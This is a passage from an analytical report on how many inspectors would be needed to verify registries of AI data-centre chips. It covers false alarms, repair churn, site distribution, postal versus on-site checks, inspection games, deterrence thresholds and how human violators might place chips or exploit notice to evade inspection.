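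At the 35% false-alarm rate in See's trial, the system would be unworkable, because it would lead to 3,500 investigations that would take more than 30 times as long as the checks themselves. Inspectors also couldn't tell a violating fleet from a compliant one until someone had investigated the flagged chips. In a sample of 230, they would flag about 80 good chips in either fleet, plus two bad ones in the violating fleet.

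False-alarm rates can also look better than they are. In the microscope study, the software wrongly flagged about 500 circuit elements, partly because of dust and debris. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes Puschner calling this "a very good rate", which it is for a comparison of millions of elements. But each of the four chips had at least six false flags, and the most advanced had 360. An inspectorate that treated any flag as a failed check would have failed all four, even if their plans had been correct.

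See and colleagues note that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much, so longer checks are not necessarily more accurate. It makes more sense to begin each investigation with the simplest steps, such as rereading the serial number or asking for the repair papers, and to reserve laboratory work for chips that remain suspicious. The final step has to be a different kind of test from the first, because repeating the same test might repeat its mistake.

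### Repairs that look like violations

Even a perfect check will produce mismatches if the registry is out of date. When a chip fails, the operator replaces it with a spare that has a different serial number. The broken chip may go back to the manufacturer, be repaired, and end up in another building. Until the operator reports the replacement, the registry lists a chip that is no longer there, just as it would if the owner had sold it. If the operator replaces a server with eight chips, eight entries are wrong.

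Fist and Grunewald compiled failure rates to find out how often this happens, and the rates vary enormously:

| Chips | Annual failure rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Titan supercomputer | About 28% | Large study of chips in use |
| Tesla K20, the chip used in Titan | 3.87% | Manufacturer's specification |
| Consumer graphics chips | 2.5% | Failure reports |
| A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip | 0.67% or 0.92% | Manufacturer's specification |
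| A100 in intensive use | About 5% | Authors' estimate |

The K20 figure appears to be a slip. The specification gives an average of 16 years between failures, or about 6% a year. The 5% estimate for the A100 is rough because it is based on the assumption that chips in heavy use fail five times as often as their specification implies, as the chips in Titan did.

More recent evidence gives a similar rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 chips that averaged at most 56.6 hours between failures. That is about 155 failures a year, or 5 for every 100 chips, although operators can fix some failures without replacing anything. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error data from a system with A100 and H100 chips to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. A large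 site will therefore have many spares, which also need to be on the registry.

Owners already replace chips that fail, so removing some for inspection adds little to their burden. At a 5% annual failure rate, they replace 100 of every 2,000 chips a year, and the CNAS scheme would remove one more for inspection. Even at the lowest failure rate, they would replace 13.

The same failures are a nuisance for inspectors. In the reference fleet, a 5% failure rate means 50,000 replacements a year, or about five a week at each site. The number of wrong entries at any moment depends on how quickly operators report the replacements.

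| Delay in updating the registry | Wrong entries at any moment | Chance that 230 checks hit at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 137 | 3% |
| Two weeks | 1,918 | 36% |
| Three months | 12,500 | 94% |

Prompt reporting of repairs may save inspectors more work than faster inspections would. If repairs took three months to appear in the registry, legitimate ones would leave more gaps than the 10,000-chip violation inspectors are trying to catch. Cutting the delay to one day would make mismatches rare enough to investigate each one properly.

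An owner who has sold a chip can report it as broken, so inspectors need more than prompt reports. They need to see the broken chip, or get confirmation from the manufacturer or the plant that destroyed it. They should also choose some of the chips they check from the repair list.

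## How does a number of checks become a number of inspectors?

If inspectors travel to the chips, the reference fleet needs about 10 inspectors to make 230 checks in each six-month window. They would spend very little of their time on the checks, since a year's 460 checks take about 77 hours in total, or two weeks' work for one person. They would spend the rest travelling, getting into buildings and writing reports.

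### The staffing formula

An inspectorate's workload consists of trips and checks. Adding the two in inspector-days and dividing by the days that one inspector works in a year gives the number of inspectors:

inspectors = (visits × team size × days per visit + checks × hours per check ÷ hours per day) ÷ working days per inspector per year

The number of visits depends on how many different sites hold the chips in the sample.

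The reference calculation assumes teams of two. Working in pairs gives every finding a witness, which helps if the owner later disputes it, and makes it harder to bribe or threaten an inspector. One inspector can also stay with an opened server while the other talks to the operator. A search for undeclared chips would need a larger team so that some inspectors could cover the exits.

Four days per visit allows one day to travel out, one on site, one to travel back and one to write the report. A site near the inspectors' office might take two days, and one with strict security might take more than four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that sensitive facilities could give foreign inspectors less physical access and impose tighter security on their visits. Baker quotes an IAEA account in which checking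 the full inventory of a large nuclear facility takes up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. That is up to 140 inspector-days, compared with eight for a visit to check one or two chips.

A check takes ten minutes of one inspector's time, and a working day is eight hours. If both inspectors had to be present for every check, the time spent on checks would double but still be under 20 inspector-days a year.

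The last input is 220 working days a year, which is 261 weekdays minus about 41 days of leave, public holidays, illness and training. This is optimistic for a job with this much travel, because at four days per visit each inspector would make 55 trips a year, more than one per working week. The figure also doesn't account for the months before a recruit can work unsupervised. If inspectors stayed for five years and spent the first six months in training, an inspectorate would need 11 on the payroll to have 10 in the field.

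### Working through the reference fleet

A random draw of 230 chips will not fall on 230 different sites, because some sites will hold two or more of the selected chips. With S sites of equal size, each draw misses a given site with probability 1 − 1/S, so the expected number of sites that n draws hit is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^n)

For 200 sites and 230 draws, the expected number of sites to visit is 200 × (1 − 0.995^230), or about 137. The other 63 sites have no chip in the sample, so inspectors do not visit them in that window.

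With two windows a year, there are 274 visits. Each visit takes two inspectors four days, for a total of about 2,190 inspector-days. The 460 checks take 10 minutes each, which adds 77 hours, or about 10 inspector-days. If each inspector works 220 days a year, the total of 2,200 inspector-days requires 10 inspectors.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the reference calculation | Inspectors |
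|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One inspector per visit instead of two | 5 |
| Four inspectors per visit | 20 |
| Two days per visit instead of four | 5 |
| Seven days per visit | 17 |
| 45 minutes per check instead of 10 | 10 |
| Eight hours per check | 12 |
| 150 working days a year instead of 220 | 15 |

Doubling the team size doubles the staff needed, but making each check almost 50 times longer adds only two people. If it already takes an inspectorate eight inspector-days to reach fewer than two chips, it should therefore choose the thorough check over the quick one.

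The calculation assumes that inspectors draw all 230 chips at the start of the window, keep the list secret and spread the visits over six months. If they drew a new batch every two weeks, as CNAS proposes, chips at the same site would often be drawn in different batches and need separate visits. Each batch of about 18 chips would be spread across 17 sites, so inspectors would make roughly 440 visits a year. That would take 16 inspectors, six more than drawing all the chips at once, but they would not have to keep a list secret for months.

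Faster visits require many more inspectors. Suppose inspectors had to reach all 137 sites within two weeks of the draw, so that owners had little time to move chips between sites. A pair can make two and a half four-day visits in ten working days, so the inspectorate would need 55 pairs, or 110 people. Most of these inspectors would have little to do until the next draw.

Combining visits saves staff. A pair that visited three neighbouring sites on one trip would need eight days instead of twelve, and if every trip worked this way, seven inspectors would be enough. But the first visit might warn the operators of the other two sites.

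States may also refuse 274 visits a year. Wasil and colleagues see a precedent for data centres in an arms-control treaty that allowed only a limited number of highly structured inspections. With a cap of 100 visits, inspectors couldn't go to every site that held a randomly drawn chip. They would have to choose the sites first and then draw chips from those sites, which changes the odds of detection.

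### Why the number of sites matters so much

The number of visits in a window can't exceed the number of sites or the number of checks, whichever is smaller. The table shows the effect for five fleets, with the violation size still at 10,000 chips.

| Fleet | Sites | Checks per window | Sites visited per window | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million chips | 20 of 50,000 | 230 | 20 | 1.5 |
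| 1 million chips | 200 of 5,000 | 230 | 137 | 10 |
| 1 million chips | 2,000 of 500 | 230 | 217 | 16 |
| 10 million chips | 200 of 50,000 | 2,302 | 200 | 15 |
| 10 million chips | 2,000 of 5,000 | 2,302 | 1,368 | 100 |

A fleet ten times larger needs ten times as many checks. If the extra chips go into the existing 200 sites, inspectors visit every site in every window and spend two hours at each, making about a dozen checks. The staff rises from 10 to 15. If the extra chips go into new sites of the same size, the staff rises to 100.

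More sites make little difference when there are few checks. Spreading the original million chips over 2,000 sites would raise the staff only to 16, because 230 checks require at most 230 visits. But once there are many more checks than sites, adding sites creates much more work than adding checks.

For the same reason, the number of inspectors grows more slowly than the number of checks as targets get stricter. Raising the detection probability in the reference fleet from 90% to 99% doubles the checks, but many of the added checks are at sites inspectors would visit anyway. The number of sites visited rises from 137 to 180, and the number of inspectors from 10 to 13. A sensitivity of 50% has the same effect. Catching the loss of 750 chips instead of 10,000 takes more than 13 times as many checks but only 50% more inspectors, 15 in total.

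A shorter window brings no such reduction, because each new sample requires a new round of visits. With 30-day windows, the reference fleet would need 60 inspectors.

### Where AI chips are in late 2026

No public list shows how many AI chips each site holds. In 2023, estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and Baker assumed that far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI hardware using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its database now covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

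The sites vary widely in size. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100 chips, and the next four range from about 769,000 to 1,019,000. These figures measure performance, so a site with more powerful chips than the H100 has fewer physical chips than its figure. The average site in the database has about 159 megawatts (MW). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier system, Colossus, needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips in March 2025. At that rate, the average site could power roughly 100,000 chips, or somewhat fewer of the newer models, which use more power. A site in the reference fleet, with 5,000 chips, would need 7.5 MW.

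Nearly half of the world's AI computing power is concentrated at 99 sites, so a staff of about seven could inspect every site twice a year, working in pairs and spending four days on each visit.

The other half is harder to plan for. Epoch AI says its database may be missing many data centres under 100 MW. If power is roughly proportional to computing capacity, the missing sites have about 18 GW between them. If they average 50 MW, there are about 370, and visiting each one twice a year would take another 27 inspectors. If they average 10 MW, there are more than 1,800, and the same visits would take about 134 inspectors. These are upper limits for two windows a year, because a random draw would skip some of the smaller sites. Counting the small sites would still narrow a staffing estimate more than measuring how long the checks take.

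Inspectors can't ignore small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, could let a violator combine sites of about 5,000 chips. They suggest moving AI chips into a small number of facilities without changing who owns them. In the reference fleet, going from 200 sites to 20 would cut the workload from 10 inspectors to 1.5, a larger reduction than any improvement in checking could achieve. Owners would have to move their chips and perhaps accept slower connections to their customers.

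Growth so far has favoured large sites. In November 2025, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later, the five largest sites alone had about 4.9 million. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading systems grew by 60% a year between 2019 and 2025, and they project a system with two million chips in 2030. But the number of small sites may also be growing unobserved.

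An uneven distribution of chips across sites also reduces the number of visits, because more of the randomly chosen checks fall at the same large sites. Suppose 20 of the reference fleet's 200 sites held half the chips and the other 180 shared the rest. The same 230 checks would fall on about 105 sites instead of 137, and about eight inspectors would be enough.

Export-control inspectors would not need to visit the American sites that matter under an international agreement. Pilz and colleagues found about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Inspectors checking exported chips would instead go to places like Johor in Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists two data centres. Epoch AI's coverage is still mostly American, so public data is weakest for the sites these inspectors would have to visit.

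Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An inspectorate could therefore arrange escorts, equipment and security clearance for most chips by dealing with five companies. That might save a day on some visits, though inspectors would still have to travel to each site.

### Bringing the chips to the inspectors

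Inspectors can avoid most of this travel if owners send them the chips. Shavit describes taking selected chips to a neutral inspection site, which is possible because the servers that hold them are usually easy to remove. Owners can take out storage drives and other sensitive parts first. Under the CNAS scheme, owners would mail individual chips to US Commercial Service offices, which promote American exports abroad.

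The table compares the three methods for the reference fleet's 460 checks a year. It assumes a pair at a regional centre spends two hours on each server, and one person at a mail-in office spends an hour on each chip, including unpacking and paperwork.

| Method | Inspectors, by workload | What inspectors can't see | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | 10 | Little, if they have full access | Outsiders in the building, servers out of use |
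| Server sent to a regional centre | 1 | Where the server was running, and what else is in the building | A whole server away for days |
| Chip sent by post | 0.3 | The same, plus the server around the chip | Removing, posting and reinstalling the chip |

Checking chips by post saves so much travel that the choice between post and visits depends on what evidence the postal checks miss. A chip that arrives by post shows that the owner could get it before the deadline, but not that it was at its declared site. Suppose an owner has moved 10,000 chips to a secret building across town. Inspectors who drew 230 entries and visited the declared sites would have a 90% chance of finding an empty slot. If they asked for the same chips by post, the owner could fetch each one, send it in and pass every check. Postal checks have zero sensitivity to this kind of violation, so a larger sample would not help.

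Posting chips works better against smuggling across borders. CNAS would set a deadline so short that only a chip already in the country could arrive in time. It assumes that sending one back from China or Russia would be too slow or too conspicuous. Staff would also check the parcel's receipts to see where it came from. This suits an export-control agency mainly worried about resale to China, but it is a poor fit for an agreement that restricts what chips do at a particular site. CNAS calls on-site inspection the "gold standard".

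Both forms of removal also give the owner time to prepare. The owner could reinstall approved firmware before packing the chip, although any physical damage would remain. And inspectors lose the chance to search for undeclared chips or notice that half the racks are empty.

A regional centre's one clear advantage over a visit is its equipment. Inspectors can't carry an X-ray machine through a data centre, but they could install one at a regional centre and use it on every server that came in. If an agreement is mainly meant to detect altered chips, a regional centre might provide better evidence than a visit.

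The burden on operators seems modest under any method. For visits, Baker makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The reference fleet would then lose 46,000 chip-days a year, or about 0.013% of its capacity. Sending away a server of eight chips for a week would use up 56 chip-days per check instead of 100.

CNAS would reduce the loss further by returning each chip within a day or two of its arrival and by lending owners replacements from a stock of 100 chips, which would cost about $800,000 a year. It estimates that posting a chip within one continent costs $50. Newer hardware may be more awkward to post. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips in one unit, so an owner asked to send one chip would probably have to send both.

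Some operators would pay more than this to keep inspectors out. Shavit expects the most security-conscious ones to prefer sending chips away, because foreign inspectors in a server room might see or steal something valuable. But chips can get lost in the post, and a lost chip looks the same to inspectors as one the owner has sold. If couriers lost one parcel in 200, the inspectorate would have to investigate two or three such cases a year.

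### The smallest workable staff

Any inspectorate needs a minimum staff to have people in the right places, with the right skills, when something comes up. The number to hire is the larger of this minimum and the workload, so an inspectorate with only enough work for 0.3 inspectors still needs its minimum staff.

Almost all the staff in CNAS's plan would be needed however few chips were inspected. The plan has 33 people, with three at headquarters and one in each of 30 offices. At about 500 inspections a year, each office would check about 17 chips, which at ten minutes each would take less than three hours. CNAS assumes that one office could handle up to 1,000 inspections a year, so raising the total from 500 to 5,000 would add only 8% to the cost, from $10.9 million to $11.8 million. An agency could avoid some of the idle time by giving the job to officials who already work in those offices.

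On-site inspection requires a higher minimum number of inspectors because of short-notice visits. Under ordinary nuclear safeguards agreements, the IAEA must give 24 hours' notice. Baker notes that states that accept the stricter Additional Protocol allow inspections on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. An inspectorate with similar rights would need people who could leave at once. Keeping one pair on call every day of the year takes 730 inspector-days, or 3.3 inspectors. If distances required a pair in each of four regions, that would be 13 people, more than the 10 needed for the reference fleet's routine visits. Inspectors on call can write reports or study registry data, but they can't be at a site several hours away.

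If inspectors have to apply for a visa before each trip, the host government will know they are coming, which can defeat the purpose of a short-notice inspection. An agreement would need to provide long-term visas for the whole staff in advance. If a state could also reject individual inspectors or whole nationalities, the inspectorate would need spare inspectors for that state, even if its sites made up a small part of the workload.

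Languages divide the staff in a similar way. Inspectors have to read labels and repair records, and question technicians without relying on the operator's interpreter. Suppose the reference fleet's sites were in countries with five working languages, and the inspectorate wanted three inspectors for each language, a pair plus one to cover leave. It would need 15 inspectors, unless some spoke more than one of the languages. The need for specialists raises the minimum further, because if only one person can interpret firmware reports, that work stops when that person is ill.

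These minimums matter most for small or concentrated fleets. If the reference fleet were gathered into 20 sites, the workload would fall to 1.5 inspectors, but working in pairs with cover for leave would still require at least three. If a fleet needed 100 inspectors for its visits, they could probably cover several regions and languages without extra hires, provided managers recruited with those needs in mind.

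The formula also counts only inspectors, not the people who maintain the registry, draw the samples, book the travel and decide what to do about a missing chip. CNAS's three people at headquarters would be enough only if owners kept their registry entries up to date and few checks failed.

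## How does the answer change if the violator plans around inspections?

An owner who knows how inspectors choose sites can cut the chance of detection from 91% to 19% by putting the bad chips in different places. Choosing at random from the whole registry avoids this problem, but it takes the 10 inspectors already calculated for the reference fleet, or 16 if they must also be able to return to a site they have just visited. A government that only wants to deter violations may need far fewer inspectors, provided penalties are heavy and almost certain to follow.

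### How placement defeats a cheap plan

Travel takes up most of the inspectors' time, so they could save time by visiting fewer sites and checking more chips at each. Suppose they choose 20 of the 200 sites at random in each window and check 12 random chips at each one. They make 240 checks per window, slightly more than the 230 in the original plan, but only 40 visits a year instead of 274. This takes 1.5 inspectors instead of 10.

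If the violator has spread the 10,000 bad chips evenly, each site has 50 of them among its 5,000 chips. Every check has a 1% chance of hitting a bad chip, whichever sites the inspectors visit, and the chance of detection is

1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 91%

The violator could instead fill two sites with bad chips and leave the other 198 alone. Inspectors then succeed only if they visit at least one of the two. The first is missing from their list of 20 with probability 180/200, and if it is, the second is missing with probability 179/199. The chance of detection is

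1 − (180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 19%

Checking more chips at each site would not help. At a site where every chip is bad, the first check reveals the violation, and the other sites have no bad chips to find.

The next table gives the results for placements between these two extremes, with the bad chips divided equally among the sites the violator uses.

| Sites with bad chips | Bad share at each of them | Chance of detection |
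|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% |
| 20 | 10% | 79% |
| 50 | 4% | 87% |
| 200 | 1% | 91% |

Concentrating the bad chips is also easier for the violator, who needs accomplices at two sites instead of 200. An emptied data centre might be noticeable because it would use almost no electricity, but altered chips can keep running as usual.

### Choosing sites first and chips second

Choosing sites at random and then choosing chips within them is called two-stage sampling. It is a sound method if inspectors set the number of sites for the worst placement instead of the average one. In the reference fleet, the worst placement fills as few sites as possible. If m is the number of sites needed to hold the whole violation, the number of sites to visit, out of S, is approximately

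s ≈ S × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/m))

This is the IAEA formula from the sample-size calculation, with sites in place of chips. For a 90% chance of detection with m = 2, inspectors must visit 200 × (1 − √0.1) ≈ 137 sites. Two checks per site are enough. The resulting 274 checks have a 94% chance of catching an even spread, and any placement in between gives at least a 90% chance.

The random draw of 230 chips also led to about 137 sites. The numbers match because 230 draws miss any given site 32% of the time, and so miss both of two full sites about 10% of the time. Two-stage sampling therefore saves no travel once inspectors plan for the worst placement, and still requires a staff of 10. Its advantage is that managers know exactly how many visits to budget for.

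A treaty that limits the number of visits also limits what inspectors can detect. With a cap of 100 visits a year, inspectors could visit 50 sites per window, and their chance of catching two full sites would be 44%, however many chips they checked. They would have a 90% chance only against a violator who needed eight full sites, or 40,000 chips. If a government cared about the loss of 750 chips, which would fit easily into one site, inspectors would have to visit at least 180 of the 200 sites in each window for the same 90% chance.

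### A small inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party who might gain by breaking a rule. Each chooses a plan while allowing for what the other is likely to do. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of inspections. One early example is *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Dresher warned that a violator might tamper with the items from which inspectors draw their sample in order to lower the chance of detection.

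Dresher also asked how an inspector should distribute a fixed number of inspections over a longer time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends the problem. The smallest version has two periods and one inspection.

In a simple model, inspectors can visit a data centre once a year, and the owner wants to run altered chips during one half of the year. The owner can see whether the inspectors have come. A visit always catches a violation in the same half-year but never one in the other half. The inspectors score 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the owner complies all year. The owner's score is the negative of theirs. The table gives the inspectors' score for each pair of choices in the first half-year.

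| | Owner waits | Owner violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits now | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector visits in the first half and the owner waits, the owner can violate safely in the second half, which explains the −1 in the first row. If both wait, the inspector will certainly visit in the second half, so the owner complies and both score 0.

Any fixed inspection plan fails every time against an owner who knows it. If the visit always comes in the first half, the owner will wait until after it to violate, and if it always comes in the second half, the owner will violate at once.

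Now let the inspector visit in the first half with probability x. An owner who violates immediately can expect a score of (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. An owner who waits can expect x, the chance that the inspector uses up the visit. The inspector wants to make the better of these two options as poor as possible, which happens when they are equal:

1 − 2x = x, so x = 1/3

The inspector should therefore choose at random, visiting in the first half one time in three and otherwise in the second. This cuts the owner's expected score from 1 to 1/3. Knowing the odds doesn't help the owner, because both of its options are equally good. Any other odds would give the owner a better option.

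The owner still gains on average because it can see whether the inspector has visited. If it could not, the inspector could choose between the two halves by coin toss. A violation would then succeed only half the time, and the expected score would be zero. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, draw the same distinction between on-site visits, which an operator can observe, and remote surveillance, which an operator may not notice.

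With more periods and more visits, von Stengel's solution gives the owner's expected score for a single violation as

C(n − 1, m) / (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m))

where n is the number of periods and m is now the number of visits. Over twelve months, the score is 0.85 with one visit, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. With a single visit, the inspector should give each of the first eleven months a 1 in 13 chance and the last month 2 in 13, because a visit in the last month leaves no unguarded months after it.

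The inspector also does not need to know what happened in the months without a visit, and would rarely have that information. Von Stengel proves that the best schedule stays the same however many violations the owner intends, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward.

These games can also help an inspectorate choose between a few thorough visits and many light ones. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of spent nuclear fuel with 100 seals, a full check at the end of each year and up to three interim inspections at quarterly intervals. They want the expected time to detection to be six months, even if the violator chooses the best moment to start. One interim inspection of 84 seals achieves this, as do two inspections of 50 seals each or three of 46 each. The single inspection requires the fewest seal checks and trips. Data-centre visits have a similar cost structure,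 so fewer, longer visits may be better if only the average delay matters.

### How much detection is enough to deter

So far the detection probability has been a political choice, but it can also follow from the violator's incentives. Let G be the owner's gain from a violation that nobody detects, and L the loss if inspectors do detect it, both compared with complying. The owner can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × L

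from violating and zero from complying. Violating is a bad bet if the first figure is below zero, which means that

p > G/(G + L)

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. If the state would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain from the violation, any detection probability above 20% is enough to deter it. The same reasoning applies to ticket inspections on public transport, where the threshold in Avenhaus's model is the fare divided by the fine. A fine of 20 times the fare therefore deters fare evasion if inspectors check more than one in 20 passengers.

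The table converts the threshold into checks and staff for the reference fleet, using a random draw from the whole registry.

| Loss if caught | Threshold for p | Checks per window | Inspectors, by workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 11 | 0.8 |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 23 | 1.6 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 69 | 4 |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 161 | 8 |
| A ninth of the gain | 90% | 230 | 10 |

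By this standard, the cheap plan nearly meets the 20% threshold. Its worst-case chance of detection is 19%, and visiting 22 sites per window instead of 20 would raise it to 21%. For an owner who needs a full year, a 20% chance of detection in each window means a 36% chance overall.

Arms-control officials often object that such models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. The more serious objections concern the values of G and L.

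The penalty may never arrive. Other governments may doubt the evidence, or may need the violator's cooperation on something else. Let r be the chance that detection leads to the penalty, and suppose that the violator otherwise keeps the gain. The threshold becomes

p > G / (r × (G + L))

With L at four times G, a 50% chance that detection leads to punishment raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 20% to 40%, and a 25% chance raises it to 80%. If punishment follows detection less than 20% of the time, even certain detection does not deter, so no number of inspectors is enough.

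Some gains also can't be reversed. Shavit points out that once someone has trained a model in violation of a rule, others can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) without anyone noticing. A violator caught after training ends therefore suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. Deterrence then requires p > G/L. This raises the threshold only from 20% to 25% if L is four times G, but from 50% to 100% if they are equal.

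The original threshold would apply again if inspectors caught the violator before the run ended, but p would then have to be the chance of catching the violation in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models inspectors who must detect a violation within a critical period. The 54% chance of catching a two-month training run with evenly spread checks would deter an owner whose loss if caught was at least as large as the gain from cheating, but not one whose expected gain was twice the loss.

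A government that believed an illegal model would give it a lasting military advantage might accept almost any trade sanction. Outsiders would not know how much it valued that advantage, and the government might not have a clear figure either. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that in many applications analysts can estimate such values only very roughly or not at all. They also warn that one detection probability cannot suit several states with different incentives. They quote the statistician Carl Bennett's complaint that IAEA administrators who tried to set one were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

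False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make compliance less attractive. If a compliant owner has a chance α of being falsely accused and loses F when that happens, the threshold rises to (G + αF)/(G + L). With L at four times G and F equal to G, a one in five chance of a false accusation would raise the threshold from 20% to 24%.

Some violators may not respond to incentives. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, divides treaty partners into violators, compliers and "deterrables", who comply only if they fear detection. A 20% detection probability might be enough to deter the deterrables, but four out of five violators would go undetected in any one window. Shavit assumes that a violator will cheat only if it can still appear compliant afterwards, which leaves out a state willing to be caught once it has its model.

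A low threshold therefore seems best suited to commercial resale. A company that depends on buying more chips has a lot to lose, and the authority that finds the violation can often impose the penalty itself. For an agreement between rival states about dangerous models, that threshold is better treated as a minimum, and a target of 90% or more is easier to defend.

### Fewer visits for trusted operators

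An inspectorate could save staff by visiting trusted operators less often. Suppose that 150 of the reference fleet's sites belong to companies with good records and 50 to companies that inspectors know little about. Visiting all 50 less familiar sites in each window, and none of the others, would take fewer than four inspectors. But a violator could then put all the bad chips at trusted sites and face no risk of inspection. It might buy a trusted company, bribe its managers, or behave well until inspectors trusted it.

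Inspectors can close this gap by giving every site a minimum chance of a visit. If they also visited 16 of the 150 trusted sites at random, they would have a 20% chance of catching a violator who had filled two of them. That is just enough to deter the violator if L is four times G. The staff would rise to about five, half the number for the uniform plan.

The saving comes entirely from accepting a lower detection probability at trusted sites. If the government wanted a 90% chance of detection wherever the bad chips were, inspectors would have to visit 103 of the trusted sites, the same proportion as in the uniform plan. Lower scrutiny therefore makes sense only if trusted operators have less to gain from a violation or more to lose if inspectors catch them, and a good record is weak evidence of either.

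Avenhaus similarly reports that, for groups of items in arms control, inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain, and that violators will concentrate on the same places. For AI chips, that gain might depend on the hardware as much as on the owner. A site with 5,000 new chips and fast connections between them would be more useful for training than one with 5,000 old chips, so it should be more likely to be inspected, even if its operator is well known.

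*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses how inspectors should allocate effort between two inspected parties. If each extra unit of effort improves detection less than the one before, they should divide their effort between the parties. If each extra unit improves detection more, they should choose one party at random and concentrate on it.

Whether inspectors should split their effort between two owners or spend it all on one chosen at random depends on the task. Checking individual chips has diminishing returns, which favors splitting. If 1% of the chips in each owner's fleet were bad, 115 checks on each fleet would give each owner a 69% chance of being caught, compared with 45% if all 230 checks went to one owner chosen at random. Searching a building for undeclared chips may work the other way. If a proper search takes eight people, sending four to each of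 two buildings might find nothing in either, while sending all eight to one building chosen at random would give each owner a 50% chance of being caught.

### Notice and routine

Advance notice can defeat a good sampling plan, depending on what the owner learns. If the owner learned which 230 chips the inspectors had drawn, only 2.3 of them on average would be missing from their racks. The owner could pass the inspection by putting two or three chips back, while almost all of the 10,000 missing chips stayed in use elsewhere.

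If the owner learns in advance which site will be inspected, but nothing else, the best placement changes. A violator who has emptied two sites would have to bring back 5,000 chips before the inspectors arrived. A violator who has taken 50 chips from each of 200 sites would need to return only 50, or about seven servers, and could remove them again after the visit. The IAEA must ordinarily give 24 hours' notice, which might be enough time if the missing chips were in the same region. In that case, the even spread, which was the easiest placement to catch without notice, would be almost impossible to catch. Two hours' notice would make returning the chips in time much harder.

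Notice can also leak through travel bookings or a careless colleague. If the owner learned of half the visits early enough to put everything in order, the 230 checks would be about as effective as 115, and the chance of catching evenly spread violations would fall from 90% to about 68%.

Munich's transport system had a related problem. According to Avenhaus, its inspectors checked passengers about as often as the theory recommends. At that rate, fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Part of Avenhaus's explanation is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check could begin, so they were less likely to be caught than the inspection rate implied.

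A predictable routine helps a violator in a similar way, even if every individual visit is a surprise. Under the plan with 10 inspectors, each selected site gets only one visit per window, so an owner who has just had a visit knows that nobody will return before the next window. If the visit came in the first month, the owner would have about five months free, more than enough for a two-month training run. The same problem arises in the two-period game, where the owner can violate safely once the inspector has used the only visit.

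A violator who knows that a newly inspected site won't be visited again soon can remove its chips right after the inspection. Drawing a new batch of chips to inspect every two weeks removes this safe period, because a site visited yesterday is as likely to appear in the next batch as any other. An owner who emptied two newly inspected sites for two months would then face about a 54% chance of detection instead of none. This takes six more inspectors, who are worth having if the government is worried about short violations, but less so if it is mainly concerned about chips that disappear for good.

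Inspectors need to keep their randomly chosen visits secret, but they can publish the odds of a visit. Von Stengel shows that if a detected violation hurts both sides, an inspector does better by publicly committing to the inspection probabilities. The owner then complies for as long as inspections remain. The commitment has to be credible, because an inspector who expects compliance will be tempted to save money by skipping inspections. Von Stengel suggests using a random device whose odds the owner can verify. An inspectorate could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its visit list at the start of each window and release the list at the end, so that owners could confirm that nobody had changed it.

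Short notice may also reduce the gain from a violation. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report, counts this effect alongside the higher chance of detection. An owner who expects inspectors at any moment might have to keep stolen chips near their declared site, or interrupt a training run to put them back. If these precautions reduced the gain by a quarter, and the loss if caught stayed at four times the original gain, the deterrence threshold would fall from 20% to 16%.

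## What do the published estimates for AI chips say, and why do they differ?

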